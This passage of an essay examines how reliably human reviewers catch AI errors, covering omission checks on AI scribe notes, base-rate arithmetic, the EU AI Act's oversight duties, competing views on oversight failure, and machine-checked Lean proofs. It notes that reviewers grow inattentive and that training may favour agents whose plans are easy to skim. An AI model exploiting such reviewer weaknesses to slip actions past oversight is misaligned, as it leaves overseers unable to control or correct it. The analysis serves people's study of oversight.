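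Averaging the answers in the last step works less well, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the result. On the same set of notes, at the same 2.1% false alarm rate, averaging caught 7.6% of notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Flagging missing "supporting" facts as well raised the catch rate on the full set to 59.0%, but the software then flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes often leave out minor details.

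The method in the table's last row uses a prompt that a program produced by repeatedly rewriting it and keeping the versions that scored better. With this prompt, one model lists the facts and checks them all, but the method works only if the model can reason at length. It costs about 5 cents per note when the software checks one note per consultation, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps. Its d′ is about the same as that of the separate steps, but its criterion is lower, so it catches more omissions and raises more false alarms. It gives only a score, so the doctor still has to find out what is missing.

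Both methods nearly always miss an omission when the fact is gone from its main place in the note but still appears elsewhere. Of 57 such test notes, checking each fact separately flagged none, and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions do less damage because the information is still in the note, but a later reader who consults only the allergies section could miss an allergy mentioned under the treatment plan. Checking each fact separately is also poor at detecting invented statements, since adding a false sentence does not remove any true ones, so another check is needed for those.

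The test may favour these methods, because the researchers built it by listing facts from transcripts, much as the methods do, but results on real notes are somewhat reassuring. A panel had verified omissions in 87 notes from commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 45 of these notes and, in 34 of those, identified the same missing fact as the panel.

But the false alarm rate was much higher on real notes. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with verified omissions and 22.4% of those without, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Suppose 18% of 1,000 notes contain an omission, the share the Davis physicians found in their drafts. Checking each fact separately would produce 44 correct flags and 22 false alarms at the rates from the constructed test, but 93 correct flags and 184 false alarms at the rates from the real notes. Some of those false alarms may be real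 omissions that the panel had not recorded, but doctors would still see many more flags than the constructed test suggests.

### Would it help a doctor?

Fox and colleagues did not test whether doctors catch more omissions with these methods. A physician on the research team examined ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best ordinary checker disagreed. Without knowing which method had made which judgement, the physician sided with the step-by-step method every time. This supports the software's judgements, but it does not show how a busy doctor would respond to them.

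There is reason to expect AI flags to help somewhat. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, Wikipedia passages improved people's judgement because they gave people something to compare with the claim. Similarly, a doctor can check a flag about the lost weight against memory or the transcript. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the suggested answers came with arguments but no outside source, and people mostly became more willing to agree.

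Notes without a flag may be the greater danger, because a doctor could assume that nothing is missing from them. Suppose a doctor alone catches 30% of omissions, roughly the rate for physicians in the planted-error study by Biro and colleagues, and the software catches 25%. If the two catch omissions independently and the doctor acts on every correct flag, together they would miss 0.70 × 0.75, or 52.5%, of omissions and catch 47.5%.

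If the doctor stopped looking for omissions and relied on the flags, the catch rate would be 25%, worse than the doctor working alone. The software would do harm if it reduced the doctor's own catch rate from 30% to less than about 7%. An experiment with planted omissions would have to report separately the doctors' catch rate for omissions the software missed to show how far that rate falls.

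## What human review can and cannot guarantee

Patients, clients and courts are exposed to whatever errors remain after review. How many remain depends on how common errors were before review as well as on the share the reviewer catches, so the catch rate alone does not determine whether few or many are left.

### Fewer errors and less protection

The table returns to the reviewer with a d′ of 2, who uses the best criterion for the stated costs.

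| Base rate | Harm of a miss compared with a false alarm | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Caught | Passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 100 | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | Equal | 10 | 1 | 9 | Under 1 |
| 1% | 99 times as great | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 157 |

When a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, the share of outputs with errors that pass review falls from 5.4% to 0.9%. Nearly all of the safety then comes from the model, because the share would be only 1% without any review. If each output takes two minutes to read, the reviewer spends about 43 minutes per error caught with the old model and about 34 hours with the new one.

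An organisation can accept this if the errors are minor, unrelated to each other and easy to correct later. It might even stop reviewing such outputs and use the 34 hours for something else.

The nine errors that pass would do as much total harm as the earlier 54 if each were six times as harmful on average. The reviewer could flag more readily, as in the bottom row, and let through only 1.6 errors. But someone would then have to resolve 157 false alarms, and a reviewer without time for them will probably go back to approving nearly everything.

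A better model may also lead people to produce far more output. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that where errors do serious harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate. Suppose the organisation in the table adopts the better model and produces 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000. Reviewers now catch about 10 errors, down from 46, and miss about 90, up from 54. Managers see only the errors that somebody caught, so they would think things had improved.

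More output also leaves less time to check each item. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while if the workload keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, and it applies to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and journals, whereas a hospital has more control over its caseload.

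An AI system may also repeat the same error. Suppose an AI scribe misreads the same abbreviation in 100 notes, and the doctor reviewing each note has an independent 10% chance of noticing. The doctors will miss about 90 of the errors, but the chance that they miss all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Reviewers who miss most individual errors can therefore still reveal a repeated fault, as long as the first one to notice reports it and someone searches the other notes. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs in real time.

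The alarm fails if all the reviewers miss the error for the same reason. If no doctor in the hospital knows what the abbreviation should mean, adding more readers won't help. Many hospitals may also use the same scribe, so the same unnoticed error could reach patients in all of them.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

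- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now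 have to take measures that support such understanding.

An inspector can easily confirm that an override or a stop button works, but not nearly as easily that a person will know when to use it. Few of the physicians in the heart-sound trial mentioned the AI's breakdown unprompted, and the tutors left most of the AI's wrong labels in place.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't make people immune to it. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still made their diagnoses worse. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to set a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers recognise their own automation bias. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could show that it had trained its reviewers and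 given them the necessary controls without knowing whether they catch any errors.

Sterz and colleagues find the article's list uneven. The stop button is very specific, while "understand" could mean almost anything. The list names automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It also covers the system's output but not its input, which a reviewer may need to see to judge the output. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details, and courts will eventually have to decide what counts as effective.

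Some reviewers will lack information because their employer lacks it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment software built on another company's language model. The software's maker is responsible for complying with the Act but may be unable to get technical details from the model's developer. The recruiter who uses the software is then even less able to understand its limitations.

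The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This design is sound because either person can block a mistake. But both are checking a match that the machine has already proposed, so they may defer to it in the same cases, and the second confirmation would then add less protection than it seems to.

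### False assurance, or a safeguard under conditions?

Green (2022) argues that such rules can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then create a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. A democratic body would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

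The experiments support Green's demand for evidence more than the general claim that people can't do the job. In the trial of discharge documents for children, review was more effective against one kind of error than another. Doctors removed most of the model's unsupported statements but corrected only about a quarter of its wrongly expanded abbreviations.

Sterz and colleagues defend oversight when reviewers have power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. These four conditions explain the discharge documents fairly well. The doctors had the same power to edit both kinds of error, but they may have had the knowledge to notice only one. An organisation therefore has to check whether the conditions hold for each kind of error as well as each reviewer.

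The conditions are more useful for ruling out effective oversight than for proving that oversight works. A rater who can't look anything up clearly lacks the knowledge to reject a well-made false citation. But it is hard to say in advance how much knowledge is enough, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective an overseer needs to be. In practice, the best evidence that reviewers know enough is that they catch the errors.

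Their account also helps to decide who is to blame. They argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, though they warn against treating this as a legal definition. The lawyer in the Avianca case could have looked up the invented decisions in a legal database, so it was fair to blame him. But if a rater had no sources to check an answer against, an organisation that blames the rater for approving a false one is doing what Green objects to. Naito mentions the term "moral crumple zone" for someone like this rater, who absorbs the responsibility without having had real control.

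Holding reviewers accountable may make them more attentive, but it can also lead them to let more errors through. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let errors pass to avoid having to explain themselves. Such a rule requires an explanation when reviewers flag an error but not when they approve an output.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that the conditions may hold at first but later fail. They argue that AI agents are now designed in ways that damage the abilities oversight depends on. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging a fast stream of plans, commands and results. As they hand over more of the work, they get less practice at it and become worse at judging it. If developers treat hasty approvals as a sign of success, training can favour agents whose plans are easy to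 skim.

There is good evidence that the approval process itself encourages inattention. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence for a long-term decline in how well people review is less direct. It includes developers' accounts of their own work, research on lost skills, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether the same person catches fewer of an agent's errors after months of using it.

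One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Adaptation could also weaken review, since users may learn to approve prompts more quickly.

The three positions differ most over what to do when oversight fails. Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the agent and the reviewer's job, for instance by assigning a reviewer who does not benefit from approval. Sterz and colleagues would look for the missing condition and try to supply it. Green would not let an agency adopt the algorithm without evidence that the oversight works. Redesign is a good answer when reviewers could recognise an error but are tired, rushed or inattentive. If they can't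 tell the error from a correct output, breaks and better incentives won't help, and Green's position is stronger unless the organisation finds another way to check.

### Checking without relying on reading

The other way is to produce output that people can check by means other than reading it. Running a program's tests exposes some bugs that a reader would miss, although a wrong program can still pass weak tests, as happened with the small models that Wen and colleagues trained. Linking each sentence of a clinical note to the recording would expose the error "Blood test in one week", but not the omission of the remark about lost weight.

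Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the harm of missed errors, though it doesn't change how many errors reviewers catch. If an agent moves files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, its user has time to notice a mistake and restore the files. Some actions can't be reversed, such as emailing a patient's record to a stranger. An organisation could let agents take reversible actions freely and require human approval only for the rest, which would also mean fewer prompts.

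Mathematics now offers the most complete substitute for human reading. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption in computer science ("How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science", The New York Times, 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods existed, but the hypothesis was that, for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm can always solve the problem within 2^(δn) steps.

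A mathematician who reads a long proof of such a result could miss a plausible error on any page. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in "The Exponential Time Refutation", reports that this one came with a proof checked by machine in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify it. Checking works roughly like this:

1. Someone, or an AI, writes the definitions and the theorem in Lean.
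2. The proof follows in the same language, with every step spelled out or generated by software.
3. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions and earlier results.
4. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

The kernel applies fixed rules, so elegant wording can't make it accept a false step. An AI critic is different because somebody else has to check its verdicts. People do have to trust the kernel, but it is the same for every proof, so experts can examine it thoroughly once. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), about an earlier 249-page set of OpenAI proofs, describes this as moving trust from the model to the kernel.

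Someone still has to read the theorem and its definitions, because Lean cannot check whether they express the intended question. For example, the formal statement might allow a different program for each number of variables. For any fixed number, there are only finitely many sets of conditions, so some program could store all the answers in a table and look them up quickly. The theorem would be true and easy to prove, but it would have no bearing on the hypothesis, which concerns a single algorithm that works for every number of variables. The intended and mistaken statements could differ only in the order of two phrases. A reader should also check which assumptions the proof uses, since Lean will accept a proof that relies on an unproved one.

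This is the usual kind of plausible error, but it can go unnoticed in far fewer places. Experts can focus on perhaps a page of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of argument, and they can reuse definitions that others have already examined.

A proof may also be correct before anyone understands it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof in his own field was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the October result. They did so to understand the result, and whether it was safe to rely on no longer depended on how carefully they had read the original proof.

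Software can check few other kinds of output this thoroughly. Nobody can state as a theorem that a clinical note contains everything important, or that a legal argument is wise. But software can confirm that a dose is within the permitted range or that a cited case exists, and programmers can sometimes prove that code does what a formal specification requires. Reviewers can then spend their time on questions that need judgement, including whether the specification was the right one.

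### What to measure first

Before an organisation counts review as a safeguard, it should decide how many errors of each level of severity it can accept in the finished work. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever error rate it finds.

It then needs to know how many errors are in the drafts and how many are in the approved outputs. People with access to the sources, and plenty of time, should audit a random sample of each. If a share r of approved outputs contains an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

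(1 − r)ⁿ

If an audit of n approved outputs finds no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 outputs without an error. Auditors miss errors too, so if they catch only 80%, finding none in 300 outputs supports a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%.

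A clean audit doesn't show that reviewers caught many errors, because the drafts may have contained few. In the middle row of the table, review reduced errors from 1% of outputs to 0.9%. Auditors would have to check more than 150,000 drafts and the same number of approved outputs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The organisation can measure the reviewers' contribution with far fewer cases by planting errors and counting how many they catch. It should report the catch rate separately for each important kind of error, including omissions, alongside the false alarm rate.

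An evaluation of human review should also count the correct outputs that reviewers make worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce new errors and biases. If reviewers correct ten errors and create four, review has reduced the total by only six.

The tests need to take place under the usual workload, deadlines and interruptions. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in a quiet room may catch far fewer at the end of a shift. Between tests, managers can watch for signs that review is becoming a formality. Mitchell and colleagues propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. They concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure. If managers reward requests for information, reviewers will make more of them,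 even if they don't read the replies.

If the results fall short, the organisation can give reviewers better sources, have them flag errors more readily and accept the extra false alarms, reduce the number of outputs, or avoid using the AI for tasks where its errors do the most harm. It should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because a new version's errors may be fewer but harder to see, and the old catch rate would no longer apply.
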